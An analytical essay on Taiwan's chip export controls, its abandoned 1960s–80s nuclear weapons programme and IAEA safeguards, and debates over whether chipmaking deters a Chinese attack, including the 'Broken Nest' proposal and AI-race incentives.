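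On 6 December, the ministry was still studying the wider controls and discussing them with companies, according to *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026). More than four years after Washington restricted these sales, Taiwan had not made them a crime.

### Objections in Taiwan

The discomfort Bloomberg reported among leaders in Taipei was about the industry's prosperity, while companies had narrower complaints. The United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, quoted people in the industry who said a ban was bound to raise compliance costs, according to the Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with reason to look for Taiwanese critics of a ban, yet even the critics it found were worried about business rather than deterrence.

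Shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 percent, respectively, on the morning after the June report, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). In December, Taiwan's main stock index lost 5.1 percent on its first trading day after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan, although other bad news in the same filing may explain part of the fall.

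Server makers have more to lose than TSMC does, because intermediaries in Southeast Asia can be real customers or a route to China. In November, Washington began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to several countries in the region, and Gigabyte put some orders on hold while it waited for permits. *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that Southeast Asia accounts for 20 to 25 percent of Gigabyte's server business. It also reports a warning from Wu Chia-hsun, an economist at a Taiwanese research institute, that Taiwanese engineers working in China could face prosecution or exit bans because Beijing introduced rules against foreign sanctions in April.

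A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended that Taiwan review the companies the United States listed before 2022 to find gaps in its own export controls, rather than automatically adopt every American listing.

The campaigners who wanted stricter rules also cited security. Huang Cheng-han of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union said that advanced chips could strengthen the Chinese military and threaten Taiwan. His argument is compatible with the silicon shield, since China's need for ordinary Taiwanese chips could discourage a war even if Taiwan withheld the processors that might help China win it.

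### Beijing's response

Beijing objected each time but did not treat the controls as a reason for a military response. After the Huawei and SMIC listing, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling" to the United States. A month later China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to eight Taiwanese entities.

In June 2026 Chen Binhua, spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that a reported plan to tighten AI chip exports would show Taiwan's DPP "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* also reports his prediction that such controls would hold back Taiwan's chip industry and speed the loss of its advantages. He added that China kept making its own breakthroughs in chips and AI.

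Chen was speaking partly to voters and companies in Taiwan, so his words are poor evidence of how much China needs the chips. If the controls hurt badly, he would have reason to hide it. China's modest retaliation against eight entities is somewhat better evidence, because it cost China sales.

China still buys a great deal from Taiwan. Chips and parts for information and communications equipment make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports there, according to 商傳媒. Chinese customers supplied 7 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from about a fifth in 2019, so TSMC depends much less on China than it did. But China still depends on TSMC. Because TSMC has grown so much, 7 percent of its expected revenue for 2026 would be about $12 billion, compared with the roughly $7 billion that Chinese customers supplied in 2019.

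### South Africa in 2025

Taiwan has also used chip exports for its own diplomatic purposes. In 2025 South Africa wanted to move Taiwan's representative office, which serves as an embassy, out of the capital, Pretoria. Taipei announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa and dropped them two days later. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung said soon afterwards that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon but would have to respond to governments that harmed its interests. Beijing criticised the restrictions.

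Taiwan's threat to restrict chip sales to South Africa would have cost Taiwan little even if it had lasted, because South Africa buys few of its chips. But Taipei was willing to restrict sales over a question of status without any request from Washington, and a cap negotiated without Taiwan would raise the same kind of question. Taipei chose the target and the timing, and it could end the restrictions whenever it liked.

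### Why Taipei accepts these limits

Taipei's record suggests that it does not strongly believe China's need for chips protects the island. Some analysts argue that peacetime export controls weaken deterrence by leaving China with less to lose in a war. Taiwan's ministers could have raised that concern when Washington asked for controls on all Chinese customers, but their reported hesitation was about the industry.

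Taipei has given up some of China's dependence on its chips, but refusing would have gained it little, so this doesn't prove that it would do the same if it had much to lose. American rules already stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so Taiwan's own controls mostly affect smuggling and the resale of servers. The planned controls also exclude the ordinary chips that make up much of the trade with China. And because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, TSMC can sell elsewhere whatever it doesn't sell to China.

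In return for limiting chip sales to China, Taiwan got closer ties with Washington and lower tariffs. This exchange fits a belief in the half of the silicon shield theory that concerns the United States. A government that expects American forces to protect the island might willingly let China's dependence on its chips shrink to please the United States. The exchange also fits a government that doesn't believe in the shield at all and can't risk annoying the only country likely to defend Taiwan.

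A cap agreed between Washington and Beijing would offer much less of this. When Taiwan restricts sales to China, it sides with America against the country that threatens it. Under a joint cap, it would be carrying out a deal that China had helped write and that might give Beijing easier access to chips. TSMC could not replace the lost sales with other customers, as it did after losing Huawei as a customer. Taiwan might also find it hard to leave. The trade agreement allows either party to withdraw on six months' notice, but the draft AI agreement of November 2025 would require Taiwan to disable its advanced fabs if it withdrew.

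Taiwan might still accept a cap to stay close to Washington. If an American president had signed one and wanted Taiwan to join, refusing would put the island at odds with its main protector, and Washington could restrict orders from American chip designers anyway. Taiwan's help with enforcement might then matter more than its signature. American rules had covered AI servers for years while smugglers were moving them through Taiwan, and Taiwanese customs officers were the ones who stopped 56 servers from leaving. Enforcing a cap would require similar help inside the fabs from Taiwanese officials, who might see no reason to inspect them closely.

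## The nuclear weapons programme Taiwan gave up

Taiwan's leaders once hoped that nuclear weapons, like chips today, would protect the island from China. The military worked secretly towards them from the mid-1960s, and the United States made it stop, first in 1976–77 and again in 1988. Washington wanted to limit the capability itself, as a cap on chip output would, whereas recent disputes over chips have mostly concerned where companies make them and who may buy them.

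### Why Taiwan wanted the bomb

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Taiwan's authoritarian president, Chiang Kai-shek, had a defence treaty with the United States, but he and his generals doubted that American nuclear forces would deter an attack from the mainland. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, published by Thinking Taiwan, cites a CIA estimate that directly linked the Chinese test to the founding of the Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology, the military research body where the weapons work began.

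American diplomats had heard about the project by June 1966. Burr published their cables in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999). A history professor with contacts in Taiwan's security services told the embassy that Chiang was the driving force and insisted on the project even though a vice-minister of defence thought it impractical. The military had a $140 million plan that included buying reactors from the German firm Siemens. Chiang's science adviser, Wu Ta-you, persuaded him that the plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington. The purchase fell through, but Wu could not end the programme.

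So even among the few people who knew about the weapons work, some doubted that it was worth the price.

### How far the programme got

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Taiwan mainly pursued plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To use it in a weapon, a country must separate it chemically from the rest of the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. American officials worried so much about reprocessing because a reactor alone would not give Taiwan plutonium it could use in a weapon.

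Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor in 1969. It began running in April 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the military controlled. India used the same model to make plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. CIA analysts estimated that Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but INER could separate it only in a small "hot lab", a shielded laboratory for radioactive material. A Taiwanese atomic energy official said the lab would yield about 300 grams of plutonium a year. A simple bomb takes several kilograms, so at that rate Taiwan would have needed more than a decade to separate enough for one.

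Taiwan therefore tried to buy a larger reprocessing plant. The United States refused to sell one in 1969. In early 1973 a German company, Uhde, was close to supplying a plant that could reportedly process 50 tons of fuel a year. American diplomats objected in Bonn and Taipei, and Uhde withdrew under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. The day after the Americans learned of the withdrawal, Taiwan's foreign minister told their ambassador that Taiwan had decided not to buy the plant.

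By 1974 the CIA thought Taiwan could build a nuclear device in about five years. It is less clear whether its leaders would have built one. The standard history, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, describes an effort to shorten the time Taiwan would need to build weapons once it decided to. The aim was three to six months, according to the book's description at Barnes & Noble. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) likewise distinguishes Taiwan's growing capability from a decision to build weapons, which its leaders never made.

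The military planned to deliver miniaturised warheads in the auxiliary fuel tanks of Taiwanese fighter jets, according to a former senior scientist quoted in Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*.

### American demands in 1976–78

In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Ambassador Leonard Unger formally protested in September, and within days Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, gave Unger the same assurance in person, and his cabinet repeated it in public. By January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

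American experts inspected INER that month and concluded that much of its work had more to do with nuclear explosives than with electricity. An inspector then found an unmonitored exit from the reactor's fuel pond. Taiwan could have removed fuel through it, though nobody found any missing.

In March 1977 the new Carter administration asked Taiwan to back its promises by suspending the reactor, sending all its plutonium to the United States and stopping any work that could produce material for weapons. All present and future nuclear facilities would come under Taiwan's nuclear agreement with the United States. Taiwan would also have to avoid any programme that Washington judged, after consultation, to be useful for making a bomb.

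Chiang gave in by April. Taiwan suspended the reactor, closed the hot lab and cancelled its reprocessing deal. Unger reported that the leadership was making an "honest, albeit reluctant, effort to comply". All but a few INER officials believed the cover story that the reactor had stopped for routine maintenance.

American suspicions returned in 1978, when a visiting team found signs that the Chungshan Institute might be secretly enriching uranium. Chiang, by then president, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He then made his broadest pledge so far, saying his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or any nuclear device. Less than four months later the United States recognised Beijing, and the defence treaty was due to lapse. At a defence symposium around that time, a senior Taiwanese official argued for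 nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", but others there objected strongly.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the end in 1988

Taiwan began work on another reprocessing facility in 1987. By then Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, had been informing the CIA for six years, according to the description of Albright and Stricker's book. In January 1988 the CIA brought Chang, his wife and their three children to the United States, ABC 17 News reported. Chang later said he fled because he feared that ambitious politicians would use the weapons, according to Focus Taiwan.

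American officials went to INER soon afterwards and found the new facility, where Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the facility and shut down the research reactor. Taiwan also handed over its heavy water, which the reactor needed to run.

Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. The book's description says the United States used its most damaging evidence days before his death, while ABC 17 News emphasises US pressure on his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Washington may well have done both. It also insisted that Lee sign a new memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research.

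American officials kept watching Taiwan. After it processed some sands containing uranium and thorium in the mid-1990s, they soon came to inspect, including at places Taiwan had never declared to international inspectors. Hibbs (2012), in *Taiwan and the 'Gold Standard'*, describes this as the last such case he knew of. Hunter, in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, writes that Taiwan shows no sign of wanting to reopen the question, unlike South Korea, where the public has become more open to acquiring nuclear weapons.

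### Why Taipei gave way

Taiwan was building nuclear power stations with American reactors, and the United States was the main supplier of their enriched uranium. The first reactor did not start up until 1978, so during the earlier disputes Washington could endanger the whole power programme before it had produced any electricity. An American atomic energy official gave Taiwanese visitors roughly that warning in August 1973. In 1978 Congress strengthened the threat with a law that let the president suspend nuclear exports to a government that broke its commitments. Taiwan could not easily turn to other suppliers, because Washington pressed them too.

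Hibbs writes that Washington has more leverage over nuclear activities in Taiwan than anywhere else, partly because the reactor designs are American and Taiwan's nuclear regulator closely copies the American one. But he attributes Taiwan's resolve not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel almost entirely to American leverage over its security. In 1972, CIA analysts similarly thought that Taipei would consider very carefully before risking its relationship with Washington.

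Chiang gave in even though American protection was weakening. The United States removed its own nuclear weapons from Taiwan in 1974 and was preparing to end the defence treaty. A Carnegie Endowment (2007) commentary explains that he knew Washington was negotiating with Beijing, but also that Taiwan would still depend on American arms and security guarantees afterwards. As those became less certain, it became riskier for him to offend the United States.

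Doubts about American help therefore gave Taipei reason both to want the bomb and to obey the Americans. For more than a decade, it complied openly while secretly preserving the option of building one. It continued the work despite its promises in 1973 and 1976. The inspections of 1977 halted the programme for a while, and Chang's information helped end it.

### How inspectors can work in a state that few governments recognise

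The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Taiwan is not a member. In October 1971, UN General Assembly *Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* gave China's seat to Beijing and expelled Chiang Kai-shek's representatives from the UN and its related organisations. Yet the IAEA signed an inspection agreement with Chiang's government six weeks later and still inspects Taiwan.

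The arrangement took decades to build. The White House described most of it to Congress in January 2014, and *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) contains the central bargain.

1. The United States and Taiwan made an agreement of their own. From 1955 the United States supplied nuclear equipment and material, and Taiwan promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to let Americans check.
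2. The two governments brought in the IAEA. Under the three-way agreement of December 1971, the IAEA keeps a list of items in Taiwan and inspects them. American inspection rights over those items are suspended, but they revive if the IAEA can no longer do the job.
3. They linked the two agreements. The three-way agreement lasts as long as the American one or any successor to it, so Taiwan did not need a new treaty with the IAEA after losing its UN seat.
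4. Two offices took the place of the two governments. After Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept the existing agreements in force and required American officials to deal with Taiwan through a non-governmental body, the American Institute in Taiwan. Taiwan created a counterpart. These two offices signed the present nuclear agreement in December 2013.
5. They extended the inspections to everything. The three-way agreement covered only American supplies, and IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969) covered only the Canadian reactor. The United States and Taiwan now treat all nuclear material and equipment on the island as though it had come from America.
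6. Taiwan accepted stricter inspections by letter. In 1998 an IAEA official wrote to the head of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council to propose the agency's new, more intrusive measures, and the council's head wrote back to accept.

Suppose a German company wants to sell Taiwan a pump for a nuclear reactor. Germany must ensure inspectors can check how Taiwan uses it, but has no inspection agreement with Taiwan. Washington and Taipei therefore consent in writing and report the pump to the IAEA as if it were American. The IAEA adds the pump to its inspection list, and its inspectors can then check the reactor that contains it. If political pressure forced the IAEA to leave Taiwan, American inspectors could take over.

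The present agreement came into force on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S*. It bans enrichment and reprocessing in Taiwan. If Taiwan breaks the main rules, the United States can demand back what it supplied, at a fair market price. Either side can leave with a year's notice, but the controls still apply for as long as the material remains.

Taiwan's nuclear case is a precedent for binding it to an AI agreement, and in some ways an encouraging one. China has belonged to the IAEA since 1984, so Taiwan already admits inspectors from an organisation in which Beijing has a voice. But China cannot use a veto there to close a Taiwanese reactor, whereas it might be able to use one to close a fab under the draft AI agreement of November 2025.

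The nuclear inspections have also survived partly because they attract little attention. After 1971 the IAEA was under pressure to cut its remaining contacts with Taiwan. American officials warned Taipei that a reprocessing plant would need such constant and visible inspection that the agency might have to leave. Monitoring AI chips would be just as intensive, and since Taiwan makes most of them, a large part of the inspectors' work would be there. An international body probably couldn't do that work quietly.

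### What Taiwan received and what it did not

Taiwan kept its nuclear power programme. Its six American-designed reactors supplied about a sixth of the island's electricity in 2011. Under the 2013 agreement, the American side must try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, and the inspection arrangement also lets Taiwan buy fuel from other countries.

Taiwan did not receive a new promise of defence in exchange. Burr's documents record American demands and Chiang's pledges but no security guarantee, although parts of the record are still secret. The Taiwan Relations Act provided for arms sales because the United States had switched recognition to Beijing, not because Taiwan had given up the bomb. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times called the act a poor substitute for an alliance and accused Washington of stripping the island of strategic capabilities while helping China grow powerful.

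Defense One's *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) describes Taiwan as a top performer under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that still cannot join the IAEA. Taiwan is also excluded from the groups where governments coordinate controls on nuclear and missile exports, though it follows many of their rules.

For the most part, Washington did not pay Taiwan to stop. It threatened to withdraw things that Taiwan already had.

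### How chips differ from the bomb

Burr and Hibbs wrote about nuclear technology and do not discuss chips, so any comparison of the two technologies is an inference from the history.

The nuclear programme was secret, which made it easier to give up. Chiang did not have to explain himself to voters, and Burr notes that authoritarian rule gave Taiwan's leaders more freedom to decide. They could hide a concession from most of the institute's staff. Taiwan would probably find a chip cap harder to accept, because a president would have to defend it in public against an opposition that already accuses the government of giving TSMC away. But secrecy also made the nuclear promises easy to break. A chip cap would probably be harder to evade, because TSMC publishes its revenue every month and its customers count what they receive.

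INER belonged to the state, so Chiang could order it to stop. TSMC is a listed company with shareholders around the world, and the government would probably need a new law to limit its output. In 1977 Taipei's agreement was nearly enough to close the hot lab, but it would be only the first step towards a cap on chip output.

Wu Ta-you could tell Chiang Kai-shek that giving up the Siemens plan would save $140 million as well as avoid a quarrel with the Americans. Limiting chip output would instead cost Taiwan money, since chips bring in roughly a fifth of its GDP, so the finance ministry would oppose limits.

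Taiwan also has more leverage with chips than it had with its nuclear programme. Washington could have stopped Taiwan's nuclear power programme and lost little beyond sales of reactors and fuel, and Taiwan had nothing comparable to withhold. TSMC relies on American software and Dutch machines, so withholding foreign supplies could stop its chip production too, but a government that did this would also cut off Nvidia and Apple. That mutual dependence may help explain why the tariff threats of 2025–26 won plants in America but no fixed share of production. It would restrain Washington less in a dispute over a cap on AI chips that Washington had signed itself, though a ban on spare parts could also stop production of chips for phones and ordinary computers.

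Taiwan also never had a bomb, so it gave up only the chance of a future deterrent, whereas believers in the silicon shield think chips protect Taiwan now. That should make chips harder to give up than the nuclear programme was. But a cap would take away only part of Taiwan's chip output, and Taiwan would keep its fabs and engineers.

What remained in Taiwan after 1977 caused problems for Washington, which agreed to let the research reactor restart and ten years later had to insist that Taiwan close it again. Negotiators who remembered this might want Taiwan to dismantle its chip lines rather than leave them idle, and then even a temporary limit would cause a lasting loss of capacity.

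## Whether chipmaking deters a Chinese attack

Chip factories can deter a Chinese attack only if China's leaders care enough about what they would lose in a war, whereas a nuclear weapon would have let Taiwan threaten China with direct destruction. Nobody outside Beijing knows how much the loss of chips would matter to those leaders, so most of the debate is about what ought to matter to them, with a little evidence from past conflicts.

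### The threat to disable the fabs

In November 2021, during the worldwide chip shortage, the American scholars McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed turning the silicon shield into an explicit threat. They argued in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan should prepare to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, and should tell Beijing so in advance. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

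McKinney and Harris gave mainly military reasons. Deterrence by denial means convincing an enemy that an attack will fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that even a successful attack will do it too much harm. They thought denial was becoming less effective because China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. The 14-hour figure comes from one unnamed person and sounds very optimistic for an amphibious invasion, but their argument holds as long as Beijing is fairly confident of winning.

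So they looked for punishments that would not require the United States to fight. They wrote that China produced only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, though they later cited a figure of 16 percent, and that TSMC was its most important supplier. They expected that if TSMC's fabs stopped, China's high-tech industries would also stop, in the middle of a large war, and that the damage would last for years.

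Making Beijing believe the threat would be the hard part. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would go off once Taiwan confirmed an invasion. The United States could plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and Taiwan could aim missiles at Chinese fabs, including one in Shanghai. They cited Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but it had little need to take the mines because Sweden sold it ore for most of the war.

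McKinney and Harris did not think the loss of chips would deter China by itself. They wanted to combine it with guerrilla resistance, sanctions and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might develop nuclear weapons. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find it easier to wait.

A simple inequality helps to separate the parts of the argument. Suppose China attacks if

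V + pK + D > L + W + R

where:

- V is the political value to China of taking Taiwan.
- K is the value of a captured chip industry, and p is the chance of capturing it in usable form.
- D is what China would gain by cutting off America's supply of chips.
- L is the harm to China from losing Taiwanese chips.
- W is every other cost of the war.
- R is the value of leaving things as they are, including any hope of peaceful unification.

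*Broken Nest* proposes bringing p close to zero and raising L, W and R. It does not discuss D, which became important later, along with AI. Chips can change the decision only if the two sides of the inequality are already fairly close.

### Objections and the remote switch

Taiwan's government rejected the idea of disabling its fabs. Its intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators in 2022 that it had no plans to do so and did not need any. He said that the "golden hen" would lay no golden eggs if China captured it. The defence minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy its chip industry either. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris (2024) thought such statements could lead Beijing to conclude that it might capture the factories intact.

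Some American objections concerned the harm to the rest of the world. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, said in 2023 that destroying TSMC would have a $2 trillion impact on the world economy within a year. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that Flournoy seemed to want to keep buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. She may only have meant that the world would recover sooner if the factories survived. McKinney's reply to that is that the loss has to be permanent, because a loss China could reverse would deter it less.

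The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raised the more practical objection that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips to make missiles. It preferred a chip embargo on China. The objection matters more in a long war, because Taiwan would fight a short one mostly with weapons it already had.

Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page refutation in December 2021. According to McKinney, sources linked to China then spread the claim that Washington meant to "blow up TSMC", almost always omitting that this would follow an invasion. McKinney was a target of the campaign, so he is not a neutral witness. Beijing's hostility is poor evidence that the threat to destroy TSMC frightened it, because the story was also useful for turning Taiwanese voters against the United States.

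The idea returned in another form in May 2024, when Bloomberg reported that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had rehearsed this. Taiwan's technology minister implied soon afterwards that a remote shutdown could work on the machines in Taiwan. McKinney considered this cleaner than explosives because it could disable all the machines almost at once, with less risk of an accident. He also thought Dutch involvement made the threat more credible, because a Taiwanese president might hesitate to ruin the country's largest company, while Dutch officials would have less to lose.

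A remote switch needs a connection, though, and China could cut Taiwan's fifteen fibre-optic internet cables before invading. Chinese vessels have already cut the two cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast. McKinney wanted Taiwan to have a robust satellite link as a backup, but thought the network it was acquiring in 2024 was too easy to jam. He described the gain in deterrence as marginal and hard to measure.

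McKinney and Chen Ming-tong disagree about how long captured fabs would stay unusable. Chen expected them to fail without foreign parts and support. McKinney thought Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they had with older lithography machines. In *Deterrence Gap*, he and Harris added that about a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to China, and that Beijing could bribe or coerce many of the rest. Both could be right over different periods. A leader who wanted working fabs within five years would probably be disappointed, but one planning for 2049, China's deadline for becoming a great modern power, might not mind the delay.

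### Chokepoints in the supply network

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, build on the point that captured fabs need foreign suppliers. They argue that the whole production network behind TSMC deters China, and that the usual account of the silicon shield gets this mechanism wrong. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs, run them and jump to the technological frontier.

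TSMC's most advanced production lines need ASML's machines, which contain light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. The design software is overwhelmingly American, and many of the special chemicals are Japanese. Pham and Scholten call each of these a chokepoint, an essential input that comes from one company or country and has no substitute. They compare the network to the Roman testudo, a formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

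On this view, what a country trades matters more than how much it trades. A billion dollars of irreplaceable optics gives more protection than ten billion dollars of ordinary steel. Conquest also works better for some goods than others. Japan seized the oilfields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War because whoever held the land could pump the oil, but occupying Taiwan alone would not capture the chip supply chain.

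Their article is based on *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which covers all international crises and uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine which ones escalated. This method records whether each case had certain features, then looks for combinations that regularly go with an outcome. Pham and Scholten conclude that trade in complex production chains on the whole promotes peace, and they include a case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The method can show that a combination of features goes with restraint, but it does not estimate how much a given chokepoint lowers the chance of war.

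The result is also hard to apply to Taiwan. Countries that share complex production chains are often rich or allied, which gives them separate reasons not to fight. No earlier crisis involved two nuclear powers and an island that made most of the world's advanced chips.

The argument also has a gap, because fabs that are useless to China (pK close to zero in the inequality) remove one reason to invade but do not punish China for invading for other reasons. The punishment would have to come from suppliers cutting China off, and export controls have already weakened that threat. China had no EUV machines to lose, so suppliers could threaten to withhold only what they still provide, such as spare parts and software for older equipment.

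If Pham and Scholten are right, a cap on output would do less harm to deterrence than many Taiwanese might expect, because TSMC would need ASML's machines whether its fabs ran at full capacity or at 60 percent. They also accept some production abroad, such as a TSMC plant in Arizona, because it spreads risk and leaves the chokepoints distributed among allies. But they think an American plan to copy the entire supply chain at home would weaken deterrence.

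### When dependence leads to war

Pham and Scholten summarise the political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectation theory, in which dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect to keep their access to markets and resources. If they depend heavily on a trade and expect to lose it, they may start a war to secure what they need. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after the United States had cut off its oil.

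Under Copeland's theory, therefore, the effect of China's need for Taiwanese chips depends on what Beijing expects. If it expects to be able to buy them for decades, it has reason to leave Taiwan alone. If it expects Washington to keep restricting its access, it has reason to build its own chip industry, and perhaps to take Taiwan's if that fails. *Deterrence Gap* similarly argues that a country may take something essential if it can neither make nor buy it, and concludes that the silicon shield has become a "Silicon Magnet".

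China has not attacked in the four years since the United States imposed chip export controls in October 2022. This is only weak evidence against the view that the controls make an attack more likely. China has been building its own chip industry, the controls have loosened at times, and oil is much easier to capture than a chip industry.

### Politics and pressure short of war

Critics often object that China's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry. Beijing wanted the island when Taiwan exported mostly farm products and light manufactures, so they conclude that chips cannot have much to do with whether China invades. McKinney answers that this explains why China wants Taiwan but not why it has held back for 75 years. He thinks an invasion would always have done China more harm than good, and that chips have been part of that calculation for the past 25 years.

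His answer is logically sound, but it does not show that chips were ever the deciding factor. China also held back for decades before TSMC existed, when it had no Taiwanese chips to lose. The long peace is consistent with the silicon shield, but also with the American navy alone deterring an attack.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, denies that Chinese leaders weigh losses the way the theory assumes. *TSMC*, a critique of *Broken Nest* from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington research organisation, takes the related view that a thriving technology sector is important to the Communist Party but not essential to its survival, and that Xi Jinping has accepted large economic losses to strengthen the party's control. If so, losing chips would be one more loss, and a smaller one than several others.

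McKinney and Harris acknowledged in 2021 that China might one day invade regardless of the consequences. But they thought it a mistake to plan as though its leaders were irrational, because those leaders have other goals that a war would endanger, including modernisation targets for 2035 and 2049. They also quoted Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan even if the Americans handed it back, since it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Mao weighed the consequences and was prepared to wait a hundred years, but his reasons had nothing to do with trade, so the remark supports the general idea of deterrence better than it supports the silicon shield.

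Some Chinese commentators do consider chips, though mostly as something to gain. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a research body under China's planning agency, said in June 2022 that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and seize TSMC. She complained that the company was moving production to the United States. Chen Feng, a columnist, called Taiwan's chip industry a springboard for China's economic transformation. Neither speaks for Xi, and the government censored Chen Wenling's remark. Still, their comments support the idea that chips attract an attack more than the idea that they prevent one.

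Public opinion in China may also matter. *Deterrence Gap* cites two surveys from 2019 to 2021 in which 53 and 55 percent of respondents supported unification by force, compared with 7 percent in a 2013 survey. The samples differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Still, a leader under nationalist pressure in a crisis might find a chip shortage easier to explain than backing down.

China could also pressure Taiwan without invading. It could blockade the island, inspect ships bound for its ports, or keep sending aircraft and fishing fleets into the surrounding air and sea, which analysts call grey-zone pressure. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so a blockade could eventually stop the fabs without damaging them. A threat to disable TSMC would be hard to use against such pressure, because Beijing would probably not believe that Taipei would ruin its largest industry in response to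 a ship inspection.

Pham and Scholten concede that their argument applies best to a full-scale attack. They think it could extend to a blockade if governments said in advance which Chinese actions would lead them to withhold supplies, and which reversals they would reward. The Global Taiwan Institute is more hopeful that chips can deter grey-zone harassment than an invasion. It suggested that Taiwan could respond to harassment by quietly delaying TSMC's $2.8 billion expansion in Nanjing or holding back some exports. Such steps are small enough to be credible and easy to reverse, but they depend on China still buying a lot from Taiwan, so they become less useful each time a government restricts that trade.

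### AI as a reason to attack

The Chinese commentators saw TSMC as something China could use. But if Chinese leaders feared American AI enough, they might want to stop the fabs even if China could never run them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that this fear could turn America's dependence on Taiwan from the island's greatest asset into a danger.

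Many in Washington believe that whichever country builds the best AI could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. America's lead rests largely on Taiwanese chips that China mostly cannot buy. If Beijing came to believe that it was falling behind for good, it could pursue unification and slow American AI with a single attack on Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly judges that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's.

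Moving chip production out of Taiwan might make the island safer in the 2030s but give Beijing a reason to attack sooner. An attack would do the most harm to American AI while the United States still depends on Taiwan for chips, so China would gain less by attacking once that dependence ends. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, though TSMC's commitment to Arizona has grown a great deal since they wrote. Xi has also ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027.

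Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict an attack. They say that politics will remain Beijing's most important consideration, and that it is debatable whether Xi expects AI to match human intelligence soon. China has been concentrating on practical uses of AI such as robotics. Its economy is weak, and recent corruption scandals cast doubt on its military's readiness.

An attack would also slow American AI less than it might seem, at least at first, because American data centres would keep running the chips they already had even though the supply of new ones would stop. China would lose supplies too, including the ordinary chips it still buys from TSMC and the Nvidia H200s that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy in 2026.

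This motive is a serious problem for the *Broken Nest* strategy. The threat to disable Taiwan's fabs deters a China that wants to use them, since they would then be worthless to it, but a China that wants to deprive the United States of chips would be glad to see Taiwan disable them. In terms of the inequality, the threat lowers pK and makes D more certain.

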